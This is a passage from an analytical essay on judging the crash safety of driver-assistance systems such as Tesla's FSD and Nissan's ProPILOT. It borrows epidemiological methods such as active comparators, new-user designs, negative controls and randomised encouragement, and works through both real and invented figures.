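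The two answers differ only in which manual driving they compare FSD with. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, and 3.3 × 1.8 gives the original 5.9. On a log scale, about two thirds of the larger figure comes from the difference between the two kinds of manual driving. The pattern is similar when city streets are included. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives 5.1 million miles for FSD, 2.3 million for manual driving with safety features and 699,000 for the US average, so FSD's advantage is 7.3 times over the US average but 2.2 times over manual driving with safety features.

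Age probably explains much of the gap between Teslas and the average vehicle. According to Tesla's dossier, vehicles on North American roads are 12.6 years old on average. Many cars that old lack automatic emergency braking, which in the PARTS study halved the rate at which cars ran into the one ahead. Koopman points out that practically any new car would do better than the average vehicle, so the comparison doesn't show buyers whether a Tesla is safer than another new car. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made the same objection in a letter to the US road safety regulator (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

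The highway average also depends partly on Tesla's own data. Tesla explains on its safety report page that the federal databases have no comparable split between highways and other roads. The company therefore divided the national collision rate between them in the proportions it found among manually driven Teslas.

Tesla offers a second baseline, manual driving in Teslas without active safety features. These are mostly early Model S and Model X cars, which Koopman dates to before 2014, not the same cars with the features switched off. On highways in 2025, FSD had 0.18 times their rate of major collisions, compared with 0.55 times the rate of manually driven Teslas with the features, so much of the lower ratio reflects the older cars rather than FSD. Tesla uses the early cars as a stand-in for the average US vehicle because they are about as old. They are a poor match for the average vehicle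 too, because off the highway they went 776,000 miles per major collision, against 505,000 for the US average.

Tesla calls comparisons within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid, and its European figures compare FSD with manual driving with active safety features in the same countries and period. According to the car site zecar, FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving in Europe as of July 2026. EVWire reports that the figure had fallen to 4.1 by September. The equivalent figure for major collisions in North America in 2025 was about 2.5. Newer software, different roads and the habits of early adopters could all contribute to the larger European gap.

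Even comparing the same owners in the same generation of car may not be fair. Tesla's analysis of lane changes included only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD. On highways, it counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a rate ratio of 0.01. By Tesla's figures, FSD roughly halves minor highway collisions overall, so it is hard to believe that it prevents 99% of those during lane changes. A likelier explanation for much of the gap is that drivers make the difficult lane changes themselves, or take over partway through. A good comparison therefore has to match the circumstances of use as well as the car and its owner.

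### Two treatments for the same condition

Drug researchers have the same problem, since doctors choose who gets a drug. People with severe asthma are more likely to receive certain inhaled drugs and more likely to die of asthma, which can make the drugs look deadly. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Studies of preventive treatments often have the opposite bias. Frail older people are less likely to get a flu vaccine, and some studies found that vaccination halved deaths from all causes, which is implausible.

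*The Active Comparator, New User Study Design in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Lund, Richardson and Stürmer, 2015) describes a design that deals with much of this before any adjustment. Researchers compare people starting a drug with people starting another drug for the same condition, called the active comparator, rather than with people who take nothing. Everyone in the study was ill enough to need treatment and well enough to receive it, so the groups differ only in which treatment they got and in whatever influenced that choice.

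Comparing more interchangeable treatments leaves less room for hidden confounding. Lund and colleagues review a study of whether the insulin glargine causes cancer. Obesity was a likely confounder, and insurance records capture it badly. The researchers compared glargine with NPH, another long-acting insulin, and checked body mass index in two outside groups of patients. It was almost identical in people starting either insulin. They found no sign of increased cancer risk, though few patients stayed on their first insulin long enough to study effects beyond two years.

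Lund and colleagues suggest checking whether any recorded characteristic strongly predicts which treatment people get. If none does, the unrecorded ones plausibly don't either. This check would also work for driving. An analyst could try to use road, traffic and weather to predict which of two driving systems was on. If the predictions are barely better than chance, the systems are probably good comparators for each other.

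### Starting at first use

The other half of the design is to follow people from their first use of either treatment, because studies of established users can miss early harm, as the hormone studies may have done. *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials* (Ray, 2003) shows how large this bias can be with an invented study of hormone therapy and heart disease. At the start of each of four years, 1,000 women begin the therapy. Their rate of serious heart disease is 10 per 1,000 in the first year of treatment and 2 per 1,000 a year after that. Comparable women who don't take hormones have a constant rate of 4 per 1,000 a year. The study may also include 10,000 women who had already taken hormones for more than a year when it began.

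| Group | Years of follow-up | Cases of heart disease | Cases per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,000 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Long-term users | 40,000 | 80 | 2.0 |
| All users | 50,000 | 132 | 2.6 |
| Non-users | – | – | 4.0 |

In the hypothetical example, new hormone users have 30% more heart disease than non-users, but including long-term users makes hormones appear to reduce heart disease by 35%. Real observational studies found reductions of 35% to 60%, while randomised trials found no benefit. Ray thinks this discrepancy arose mostly because the women who chose hormones had healthier habits.

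Long-term users also tend to be people who follow instructions. In another of Ray's examples, 10,000 people start a drug each year and half of them quit within the year. By the fifth year, 25,000 of the 30,000 current users are people who take their medicine reliably, compared with half of new users. Such people may be healthier for other reasons. In several trials, patients who took a placebo reliably had a 30% to 60% lower risk of dying from cardiovascular disease than those who didn't.

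A new-user study of driving automation would start at each driver's first activation, after a period without either system being compared. Drug researchers commonly require 6 to 12 months without treatment. The analyst would measure habits such as speeding and phone use before that first activation, because automation may change them.

Excluding established users leaves fewer crashes to analyse. It also means there is initially no evidence about the second year of ownership, when drivers may be less attentive. The analyst should therefore keep following the same drivers and report crash rates by time since first use.

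### Automation against cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. People plausibly turn it on for many of the same reasons they turn on partial automation, such as being on a long, open stretch of freeway. Comparing driving with each system on the same roads would exclude much of the merging, exiting and weaving that people do manually. Tesla appears to have the data for this comparison. According to its *Previous Safety Score Versions*, it leaves out driving with cruise control, Autosteer or FSD when it scores drivers, so it can tell when cruise control is on. Its dossier for European regulators has no separate category for driving with cruise control.

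Some selection would remain. Drivers may fall back on cruise control where lane markings are too worn for automated steering, which would make automated steering look safer than it is. Tired drivers may prefer the system that also steers, which would bias the comparison the other way. Using only cars that have both systems would at least avoid comparing new cars with old ones. Classifying crashes by which system was on at impact would also wrongly attribute some to cruise control, such as those that follow the accidental overrides NHTSA described, in which only the steering disengaged.

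The comparison also shows only whether adding automated steering makes cruise control safer. Comparing partial automation with manual driving requires knowing the effect of cruise control itself. Suppose the same drivers have 0.5 times as many crashes per mile with partial automation as with manual driving, and 0.6 times as many with cruise control. If selective use distorts both ratios by the same factor, dividing 0.5 by 0.6 cancels the distortion and gives 0.83, or 17% fewer crashes per mile with partial automation than with cruise control.

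| True effect of cruise control on crashes | Partial automation compared with cruise control | Partial automation compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a fifth | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Adds a fifth | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Drug researchers use the same division when they compare each patient's time on and off a drug. Comparing people with themselves doesn't remove all confounding, because their health can change around the time they start the drug. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* cites a study of heart attacks in people taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The apparent effect disappeared when the researchers divided by the result for another type of acid-reducing drug.

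But a comparator can also hide real harm, and dividing by a second uncertain number makes the result less precise. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested whether this method could detect known side effects. Active comparators reduced false alarms, raising specificity by 10% to 30%, but they also greatly reduced sensitivity, so the method missed more real side effects.

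A buyer who has already decided to get automation needs a different comparison, and Koopman suggests a rival system such as Super Cruise. Comparing two automated systems removes the difference between people who want automation and people who don't, but leaves differences in cars, owners and crash detection. The analyst would also have to restrict the comparison to roads where both systems work.

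### Two assistants for the same type of task

Comparing two coding agents on the same type of task, such as moving a database to a new server, prevents bias from the choice of whether to delegate, because programmers delegated every task in the study. But programmers may give the riskiest tasks to the agent they trust more. They may also try the second agent only after the first has failed, which leaves it with the hardest tasks. Excluding tasks that either agent had already attempted would prevent the bias from these repeat attempts.

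Comparing two agents would show which one loses less data, and that may be enough for a company choosing between them, but it wouldn't show whether delegating is safer than doing the work by hand. If both agents lost data twice as often as people do, the rate ratio between them would still be 1.

### One software version against the next

Successive versions of the same system are often the closest comparators. Mostly the same people use both, in the same cars and on many of the same roads. Comparing them removes much of the difference between people who use automation and people who don't, and tests whether the update made the system safer.

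Most people who receive an update already use the system, so they are not new users in the usual sense. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant for this situation, the prevalent new-user design. It compares people who switch to a new treatment with people who have a similar history of use but stay on the old one. For software, the analyst would match each driver who installs an update with one who has used the old version for as long and is still using it that week. Drivers who update early may still differ from those who wait, unless the company decides who gets the update first.

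Matching on history matters because people who use a new product have often started using that type of product more recently than people who use an older one. In a possible example that Ray describes, newer contraceptive pills appeared to cause more blood clots than older ones, perhaps because clots are most common soon after starting the pill and women on the newer pills had started more recently.

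Matching drivers doesn't stop them from using a better version in harder conditions. Doctors do something similar with new drugs, and epidemiologists call it channelling. Painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors were designed partly to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs of the same family. In randomised trials they reduced gastrointestinal bleeding by up to 60%, according to *Direct Oral Anticoagulants, COX-2–Selective NSAIDs, and Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation*. But *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* found that doctors gave them more often to patients already at risk of stomach damage. A simple comparison of bleeding rates would therefore understate their benefit.

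A mild version of this happened when FSD driving shifted away from highways after the major release at the end of 2024. Major collisions per million FSD miles fell 20%, from 0.25 in January to October 2024 to 0.20 in the same months of 2025. If the mix of roads had stayed as it was in 2024, the drop would have been 26%.

The rate fell by about 40% on each of the three off-highway road classes but rose by 17% on highways. The highway increase could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% decrease to a 75% increase. Otherwise, the software could have got worse on highways, or drivers could have started to trust it in heavier traffic and worse weather.

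If use shifts more, the overall crash rate could rise even though the new version is safer on every kind of road. Suppose owners drive 50 million easy miles and 50 million hard ones. When driving manually, they have 1 crash per million easy miles and 5 per million hard miles. They use the old version for 45 million easy miles and 5 million hard ones. The new version feels more capable, so they use it for 30 million hard miles. The table shows two possible new versions, both safer than the old one on easy and hard roads.

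| | Old version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million easy miles, system on | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crashes per million hard miles, system on | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Crashes per million miles, system on | 1.32 | 1.96 | 2.68 |
| The same, with the old mix of roads | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| All crashes, including manual driving | 296 | 252 | 306 |

With version A, the crash rate while the system is on rises by 48%, but owners have 44 fewer crashes in total. A regulator who looked only at the crash rate might order a recall of an update that was preventing crashes. Standardising the rate to the old mix of roads avoids this mistake, and shows that version A is 29% safer than the old version in the situations where people already used the system.

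Version B also passes that test, with a rate 15% lower than the old version's, but total crashes rise by 10. It prevents 10 crashes on the miles that were already automated, but it causes 145 on the 25 million hard miles that drivers newly hand over to it, and manual driving would have caused 125 there. The old version is the wrong comparison for those miles, because without the update people would have driven them manually. An analyst therefore has to compare the newly automated miles with manual driving on similar roads, where selective use can again bias the result.

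## Negative controls: testing for hidden selection

Even a good comparator leaves some selection, and adjustment only deals with recorded conditions. An analyst can test for the remaining selection by repeating the comparison with an outcome that the system can't affect. For example, automated steering doesn't stop other drivers from hitting a car that is standing still in a queue. If these crashes are also rarer per mile with the system on, something other than the system must explain the difference, such as drivers tending to use it where there are no queues.

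Epidemiologists test for hidden selection with negative controls. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit a 2010 article by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with popularising the term, which comes from laboratory researchers who repeat an experiment with the key ingredient left out. A negative control outcome is a harm that the system can't affect. A negative control exposure is something that can't affect the harm under study, but that people choose to use in similar circumstances to the system. For instance, some cars have massaging seats, which drivers plausibly turn on when the road is calm. If crashes are rarer while the massage is on, that is probably because of when drivers choose to use it.

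Lipsitch and colleagues require, first, that a negative control have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is used to test and, second, that it share the confounders of the main comparison. Hits on a car parked overnight meet the first condition, but they would be a poor test of whether drivers avoid automation in the rain. The weather during a drive has little to do with what happens to the parked car, so a ratio of 1 would not show that this selection is absent. Analysts can often judge the first condition from how the system works, but they usually can't verify the second because the confounders of concern are unmeasured.

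### Deaths before the flu season

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. Deaths outside the flu season served as the negative control, because a vaccine can't prevent flu deaths when flu isn't circulating. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals.

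| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely than unvaccinated people to die before flu season began, but only 44% less likely during it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but this comparison isn't evidence that it did.

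The researchers also adjusted for the diagnoses in people's medical records, which moved the estimates further from 1 in every period. According to the University of Bristol's *Benefits of flu vaccine substantially overestimated says study*, one likely hidden confounder was difficulty with everyday activities, which makes people more likely to die and less likely to get vaccinated. A list of diagnoses may not show this difficulty. Without the data on deaths before flu season, the adjusted estimates would have looked more reliable than the unadjusted ones.

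### Nissan Rogues on slow roads

Cicchino ran a similar test on partial automation. The study compared 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with and without Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis with and without BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. It combined police-reported crashes from 17 US states, the manufacturers' records of each car's equipment, and mileage estimated from odometer readings. The regressions adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

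Cars with partial automation also have crash avoidance features that work in the background, so Cicchino compared these cars with ones that had only the crash avoidance features. The main comparison covered crashes on freeways and other limited-access roads. The negative control covered the same types of crash on other roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use automation.

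| Crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, running into the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, unintentional lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, unintentional lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On freeways alone, ProPILOT appears to prevent about a quarter of both kinds of crash, but the Rogues that had it did at least as well on slow roads. Slow roads aren't a perfect control, since the system can still steer below 37 mph when it is following another car. Even if ProPILOT prevented every rear-end crash while it was on, though, drivers would have to use it during driving that accounts for 43% of their crash risk on slow roads to produce a ratio of 0.57, which is very unlikely. The freeway estimate is also suspiciously large, because Volvo drivers in an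 earlier study had automation on for at most 20% of their freeway miles on average.

Headlights could explain part of the gap. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues of that age had headlights it rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package. Cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better headlights. The gap in lane departures on freeways was largest in the dark, with a ratio of 0.57. But IIHS estimates that the better headlights prevent only about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night, so headlights alone would lower the ratio to about 0.85 at most. Cicchino also expected headlights to matter less for rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has taillights. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the owners or from where they drive.

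Cicchino estimated total mileage for groups of similar cars but didn't know how it was split between freeways and slow roads. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on freeways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads per mile of total driving, even if they drove no more safely there. This would make the control ratio too low, but it would also make the freeway ratio too high, so it can't explain why both ratios are below 1.

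The study does not prove that partial automation is useless. The cars were 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the results, and newer systems may be better. Nobody knew whether the system was on in any of the crashes. The number of crashes was also small, with 73 rear-end crashes on freeways and 54 on slow roads among the ProPILOT Rogues. Because of dilution, even a system that halved crashes while it was on could have a ratio of 0.90, which this study could not have distinguished from 1.

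Cicchino's conclusion that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit from partial automation fits the data better than IIHS president David Harkey's comparison of the technology to "power windows or heated seats". The Highway Loss Data Institute had also found no significant extra benefit from partial automation in insurance claims for the same models, but those claims included many low-speed collisions that would have hidden a modest effect.

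### Crashes as a measure of exposure

Control crashes can also stand in for the mileage data that Cicchino lacked. In a method called quasi-induced exposure, the analyst counts crashes that the technology could not have prevented, such as those in which another driver hits a stationary car. A group of cars that drives more on a certain type of road should have more of these crashes there. The analyst then divides each group's crashes of interest by its control crashes.

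Suppose that on freeways, cars with automation ran into the car ahead 120 times and were hit by other drivers 200 times while standing still. For cars without automation, the numbers are 600 and 800. The ratios are 0.60 and 0.75, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.80, or a fifth fewer crashes into the car ahead with automation. The calculation doesn't require mileage data, and it cancels out differences in how completely the police record crashes, as long as those differences affect both types of crash equally.

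The method fails if automation changes the number of control crashes. Some systems brake for hazards that aren't there, and the driver behind may then hit the car. If the analyst counts all rear impacts as control crashes, the crashes the system causes will look like extra exposure and make it seem safer. A system that increased rear impacts by 20% and had no other effect would get a ratio of 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. Counting only rear impacts on cars that had been stopped for several seconds would remove most of this error. The error can also make a system seem less safe. PARTS found that other drivers rear-ended cars equipped with emergency braking 6% less often, so using rear impacts as the control would turn a true ratio of 0.50 into 0.53.

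The control crashes also have to happen in the same kind of driving as the crashes of interest. Say drivers use a system that has no effect on crashes for half of their freeway miles, but for only a tenth of the time they spend stopped in traffic. If cars run off the freeway 100 times, 50 of those crashes will happen with the system on and 50 with it off. But if the control crashes are 100 cases of a car being hit while stopped in traffic, only 10 will happen with the system on. The odds ratio is (50 / 10) / (50 / 90) = 9, so the system appears to make running off the road nine times as likely.

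### Using a control to correct an estimate

A control can also help correct an estimate. After standardisation by road class, FSD's rate ratio for major collisions was 0.51. Suppose Tesla did the same calculation for collisions in which another driver hit a stationary Tesla, and got a ratio of 0.80. FSD can't have prevented those collisions, so the 0.80 would reflect bias. If the same bias affected all other collisions, the corrected ratio would be 0.51 / 0.80, or 0.64, and FSD would prevent 36% of major collisions rather than 49%.

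The correction assumes equal confounding, meaning that hidden selection multiplies both collision rates by the same factor. *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) connects this assumption to difference-in-differences, a common method that compares two groups before and after one of them receives a treatment. The earlier outcomes act as the negative control because the treatment can't have affected them. Researchers then have to assume that the hidden difference between the groups stays the same over time.

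Analysts can relax the assumption by letting selection be *λ* times as strong for the main outcome as for the control, on a logarithmic scale:

corrected ratio = main ratio / (control ratio)^*λ*.

The corrected ratio is 0.57 with *λ* = 0.5 and 0.80 with *λ* = 2. With *λ* = 3, the benefit disappears. Uncertainty in the control also widens the corrected ratio's confidence interval. If the control's 95% interval ran from 0.70 to 0.91, the corrected ratio of 0.64 would have an interval of about 0.54 to 0.75, compared with 0.46 to 0.56 for the uncorrected ratio.

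The flu data show how badly the assumption of equal confounding can fail. Dividing the ratio during the season by the one before it gives 0.56 / 0.39, or 1.44, which would mean the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. The bias had weakened by the time flu arrived, probably because people close to death in the autumn rarely got vaccinated and many of them had since died.

Fireman, Lee and colleagues (2009) dealt with this in *Influenza vaccination and mortality* by estimating how the bias changed over time. They studied 115,823 deaths among older Californians. In weeks without flu, the odds ratio for death rose steadily from 0.34 in early November to 0.56 in January and 0.76 in August. When flu was circulating, the odds ratio was 4.6% lower than this trend predicted (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.3%). Flu raised deaths by only 7.8% on average while it circulated, so by a rough calculation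 the vaccine prevented nearly half of the deaths that flu would otherwise have caused. The control therefore ruled out the claim that vaccination halves all deaths, and helped to uncover a smaller, much more plausible benefit.

For Cicchino's rear-end crashes, division gives 0.74 / 0.57, or 1.30, which would mean ProPILOT increased crashes. But a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.03, and modest differences in where people drive could explain why the ratio is above 1. If ProPILOT owners did 10% more of their driving on freeways than other owners and 10% less on slow roads, the corrected ratio would be 1.06. The slow-road result is good evidence that the original estimate is biased, but it is too weak to show the true effect.

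### Calibration with many controls

Drug researchers often have dozens of negative controls, because most drugs don't cause most diseases. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, from the handbook of a health-data research network, describes them as research questions "where the answer is already known". Schuemie and colleagues developed a way to use them together, called empirical calibration:

1. Estimate the effect for every control with the same method as for the main comparison. The true ratios are all 1, so any departure beyond chance is bias.
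2. Fit a normal distribution to the logarithms of these ratios, allowing for the random error in each.
3. Test whether the main estimate stands out from this distribution, rather than whether it differs from 1.

Suppose the controls for a driving system have an average ratio of 0.80, and that bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. Ignoring random error, about 95% of controls would fall between 0.49 and 1.31. A collision ratio of 0.51 is just inside this range. Its ordinary *p*-value might be far below 0.001 because it is based on hundreds of collisions, but its calibrated *p*-value is about 0.08. More miles of data would hardly change the calibrated value, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from bias.

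This method assumes that the controls as a set represent the biases that could affect the main estimate, and that these biases follow a normal distribution. Each control doesn't have to share all the confounders of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrated *p*-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones if the first assumption is wrong. Calibration also makes it easier to miss real effects.

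It would be hard to find enough negative controls for driving. Schuemie and colleagues used 37 in one example and 67 in another. A carmaker could count punctures, stone chips and hits on stationary cars, but would soon run out of harms that automation can't affect. Punctures also have little to do with traffic or tiredness, so adding many controls like them would make the bias look smaller and more predictable than it is.

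### Combining an outcome and an exposure

Proximal causal inference uses both kinds of negative control as imperfect measurements of the hidden confounder. It estimates the relationship between the control outcome and the main outcome, whereas simple division assumes that selection affects both equally. In the example below, the control outcome is hits on stationary cars and the control exposure is seat massage. The system has no effect, and drivers use both the system and the massage when driving is less dangerous.

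| | Hits while stationary, per million miles | Other crashes, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| System on, massage on | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| System on, massage off | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| System off, massage on | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| System off, massage off | 0.50 | 3.0 |

With the massage on, the system's crude rate ratio is 0.50 and the control ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.67, which would still mean that the system prevents a third of crashes. We can use the massage to estimate how many more crashes to expect for each additional hit while stationary. Among miles with the system on, turning the massage off goes with 0.05 more hits while stationary and 0.5 more of the other crashes. The massage causes neither, so each additional 0.1 hits must indicate enough hidden danger to produce one more crash. Turning the system off goes with 0.1 more hits and one more crash,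 so the hidden danger explains the whole difference and the system has no effect.

In general, the analyst looks for a function *b* of the control outcome *W* and system use *A* that gives the right average harm *Y* at every level of the hidden danger *U*:

E[*Y* | *U*, *A*] = E[*b*(*W*, *A*) | *U*, *A*].

Statisticians call *b* a confounding bridge. In the example it is 10*W* − 2, whether the system is on or off. The method works only if such a function exists, which requires the control outcome to reflect all the hidden conditions that bias the comparison. The control exposure must also vary enough with those conditions for *b* to be estimated. If drivers used the massage equally often in safe and dangerous conditions, their use of it would provide no information about *b*.

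Even when these assumptions hold, crashes may be too rare to give a precise estimate. In the example, measuring the difference of 0.05 hits per million miles with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 6.5 billion miles in each of the two groups, but Tesla's 2025 data contain 1.2 billion highway miles with FSD. A company would need a much more common control outcome, such as near misses caused by other drivers, and errors in recording it would create further problems. Bots and colleagues cite a simulation in which measurement error made corrections based on negative control exposures unreliable.

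### Horns and tired drivers in Tesla's data

Tesla's dossier for European regulators includes two measures that might seem like ready-made controls. The first is horn use. FSD doesn't sound the horn, as Tesla points out, so every honk comes from the driver. From June to September 2025, North American drivers honked 0.5 times per 1,000 highway miles with FSD on and 1.6 times when driving manually, a ratio of 0.32. Off the highway, the ratio was 0.19.

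Horn use meets the second condition for a negative control fairly well, because drivers honk more in heavy traffic and tense situations, where they also crash more. But it fails the first, because FSD controls the car's speed and lane changes and so affects how often the driver gets into a conflict with someone else. People may also honk less when they aren't driving because they are less annoyed. And a driver who sees trouble may take over before honking, so the honk could count as manual driving. Treating the horn as a clean control would mean dividing the highway collision ratio of 0.55 by 0.32, which gives 1.7. That would imply that FSD greatly increases collisions, which isn't credible. Tesla's interpretation, that fewer honks indicate less aggressive driving, has the opposite problem, since it attributes to FSD a difference that may be partly due to selection.

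Tesla's European test drivers honked even less with FSD, at 0.20 times the rate of European customers driving manually on highways and 0.13 times the rate elsewhere. Tesla trains these employees to use the system with as little human input as possible, so they would be expected to honk rarely. Turn signals are an even worse control because FSD operates them itself. The North American turn-signal ratios, 1.07 on highways and 0.99 elsewhere, therefore can't show whether driving conditions were similar, even though they are close to 1.

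The other measure is fatigue, which Tesla's driver monitoring system detected 701 times in 1.58 million highway miles with FSD and 2,744 times in 2.05 million manual miles. The rate with FSD was about a third of the manual rate (ratio 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.36). Tesla says less fatigued drivers are better able to supervise the system and intervene. If FSD makes driving less tiring, fatigue is one of its effects and can't be a negative control.

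The difference may also come from how Tesla detects fatigue. According to *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page of Tesla's European owner's manual, the warning monitors the driver's attentiveness and driving, and works only when self-driving is not engaged. The North American fatigue data must come from something that also works with FSD on, but any detector that relies on drifting or unsteady steering will miss drowsy drivers while the software is steering. The sample is also unusual. It covers less than a thousandth of the highway miles in Tesla's collision data, and FSD accounts for 43% of the sample's miles, compared with 10% in the collision data.

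Tiredness can also affect whether people turn on FSD. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that Tesla began showing drivers messages such as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." A driver who follows this advice has a fatigue event while driving manually and then uses FSD for the drowsy miles. The prompts were new in September 2025, so they may have affected only part of the data, but tired drivers could have turned on FSD without being prompted. Cooper and colleagues found the opposite pattern from Tesla: commuters looked sleepier during automated driving than when they chose to drive manually. Neither horn use nor fatigue is a clean control while the system is on.

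### Controls that companies could publish

Both measures become more useful if the company takes them before the driver decides whether to turn the system on. In the target trial described earlier, the system has been off for at least five minutes at time zero in both groups, so differences in honking, hard braking or drowsiness during those minutes can't be an immediate effect of using it. If drivers brake hard 30% less often before turning the system on than before similar moments when they leave it off, they are choosing calmer conditions. Companies with detailed logs could publish this and several other controls:

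| Control | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, honking and drowsiness in the five minutes before time zero | Moments when drivers turned the system on and moments when they left it off | Misses hazards that the driver sees coming |
| Other drivers hitting the car after it has stood still for five seconds | Driving with the system on and off, on the same class of road | Mostly reflects queues |
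| Crashes soon after the car rejects an attempt to turn the system on | Other manual driving on the same class of road | Cars may reject attempts because conditions are bad |
| Crashes where the system can't operate | Cars with and without the system | Owning the system may change manual driving |

The rejected attempts are especially useful because these drivers wanted the system and didn't get it, like the "off" group in the ideal trial. If they crash less than other manual drivers on the same roads, people are choosing to use the system when driving is safer. The company would have to leave out rejections caused by glare, poor lane markings or other hazards, because including them would make this group look more dangerous.

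Future use of the system is a less promising control. A webinar from the Sentinel Initiative, a US drug-safety monitoring programme, uses air pollution as an example. Future pollution can't affect people's health today, so any link between the two suggests bias. Next week's use of automation can't cause a crash today either, but a crash today may put the driver off automation or leave them without a car next week. That would create a link even without hidden selection.

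Companies should announce their controls before looking at the results, along with the bias each one is meant to detect and the range of ratios they would accept as close to 1. Researchers often don't say which type of bias a control addresses. In a review of 184 papers, cited by Bots and colleagues, 43.5% didn't specify it, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

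The control also needs enough events. With equal mileage in both groups, an 80% chance of detecting a control ratio of 0.80 requires about 350 control crashes in the manual group, by the same approximation as before. A control with 20 crashes would usually show no significant difference even if selection were strong. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that opposite biases can cancel and produce a ratio near 1. For example, drivers might use automation in light traffic but also when they are tired. These biases could cancel for crashes in which another vehicle hits the driver's stationary car, since those depend mainly on traffic and on other people's driving. They could still distort the ratio for running off the road, where the driver's own tiredness matters far more.

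## When someone other than the user decides

Negative controls can reveal hidden selection, but they rarely measure it well enough to correct for it. Selection matters less when something unrelated to driving conditions determines who has the system or when they use it. For example, a company might give free access to randomly chosen owners, or a regulator might approve the system in one country before another. Economists call such an influence an instrument.

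### Offering access at random

In a randomised encouragement study, researchers choose at random who gets an offer, and those people can accept or ignore it. Suppose a car company offers a free year of its driving system to a random half of its 200,000 car owners, while the others can still buy it. Suppose also that people who subscribe are already safer drivers, and that subscribing cuts an owner's total crashes by 10%.

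| | Owners | Subscribers | Crashes among subscribers | Crashes among non-subscribers | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 100,000 | 50,000 | 216 | 300 | 516 |
| Not offered | 100,000 | 10,000 | 36 | 500 | 536 |

Across both groups, subscribers had 4.2 crashes per 1,000 owners and non-subscribers had 5.7. The ratio is 0.74, which exaggerates the benefit because safer drivers subscribed. The analyst should instead compare everyone offered with everyone not offered, whether or not they subscribed. That gives 20 fewer crashes per 100,000 owners. The offer raised subscriptions from 10% to 50%, so the analyst divides 20 by 0.4 and gets 50 fewer crashes per 100,000 additional subscribers. In general,

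effect of subscribing = (crash rate if offered − crash rate if not offered) / (share subscribing if offered − share subscribing if not offered).

To express this as a percentage, the analyst needs to know how many crashes the additional subscribers would have had without the system. Non-subscribers who got no offer had 500 crashes, and they include both people who would have accepted an offer and people who would have refused. People who refused an offer had 300, so those who would have accepted account for about 200 of the 500. Preventing 20 of 200 crashes is a 10% reduction, which is the true effect.

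This calculation assumes that chance alone decided who got the offer, that the offer affected crashes only by getting people to subscribe, and that the free offer didn't put off anyone who would otherwise have subscribed. The assumption that the offer affected crashes only through subscriptions is the easiest to break. If the offer came with a reminder to drive carefully that cut recipients' crashes by 2%, the estimated benefit would rise from 10% to about 15%, because that 2% would also be divided by 0.4.

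The result is an availability effect only for people whom the offer persuaded, not for enthusiasts who would have paid anyway or sceptics who refused a free year. To study the use effect, a company could randomise prompts. The car would suggest automation on a random half of freeway entries, and the analyst would compare all crashes in the 15 minutes after entries with and without the suggestion. Tesla's prompts to drowsy drivers can't serve this purpose, because drowsiness triggers them.

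Researchers have already used randomly assigned incentives to change how people drive. IGC, an economics research centre, describes a field experiment in Bangalore that tested congestion charges by giving commuters prepaid accounts and deducting money when they drove at peak times or through a certain area. Crashes are harder to study this way because they are rare. In the invented study, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 30 crashes about a third of the time, so a gap of 20 would not be good evidence of an effect. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 2 million owners in each group.

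### Outages, free trials and withdrawals

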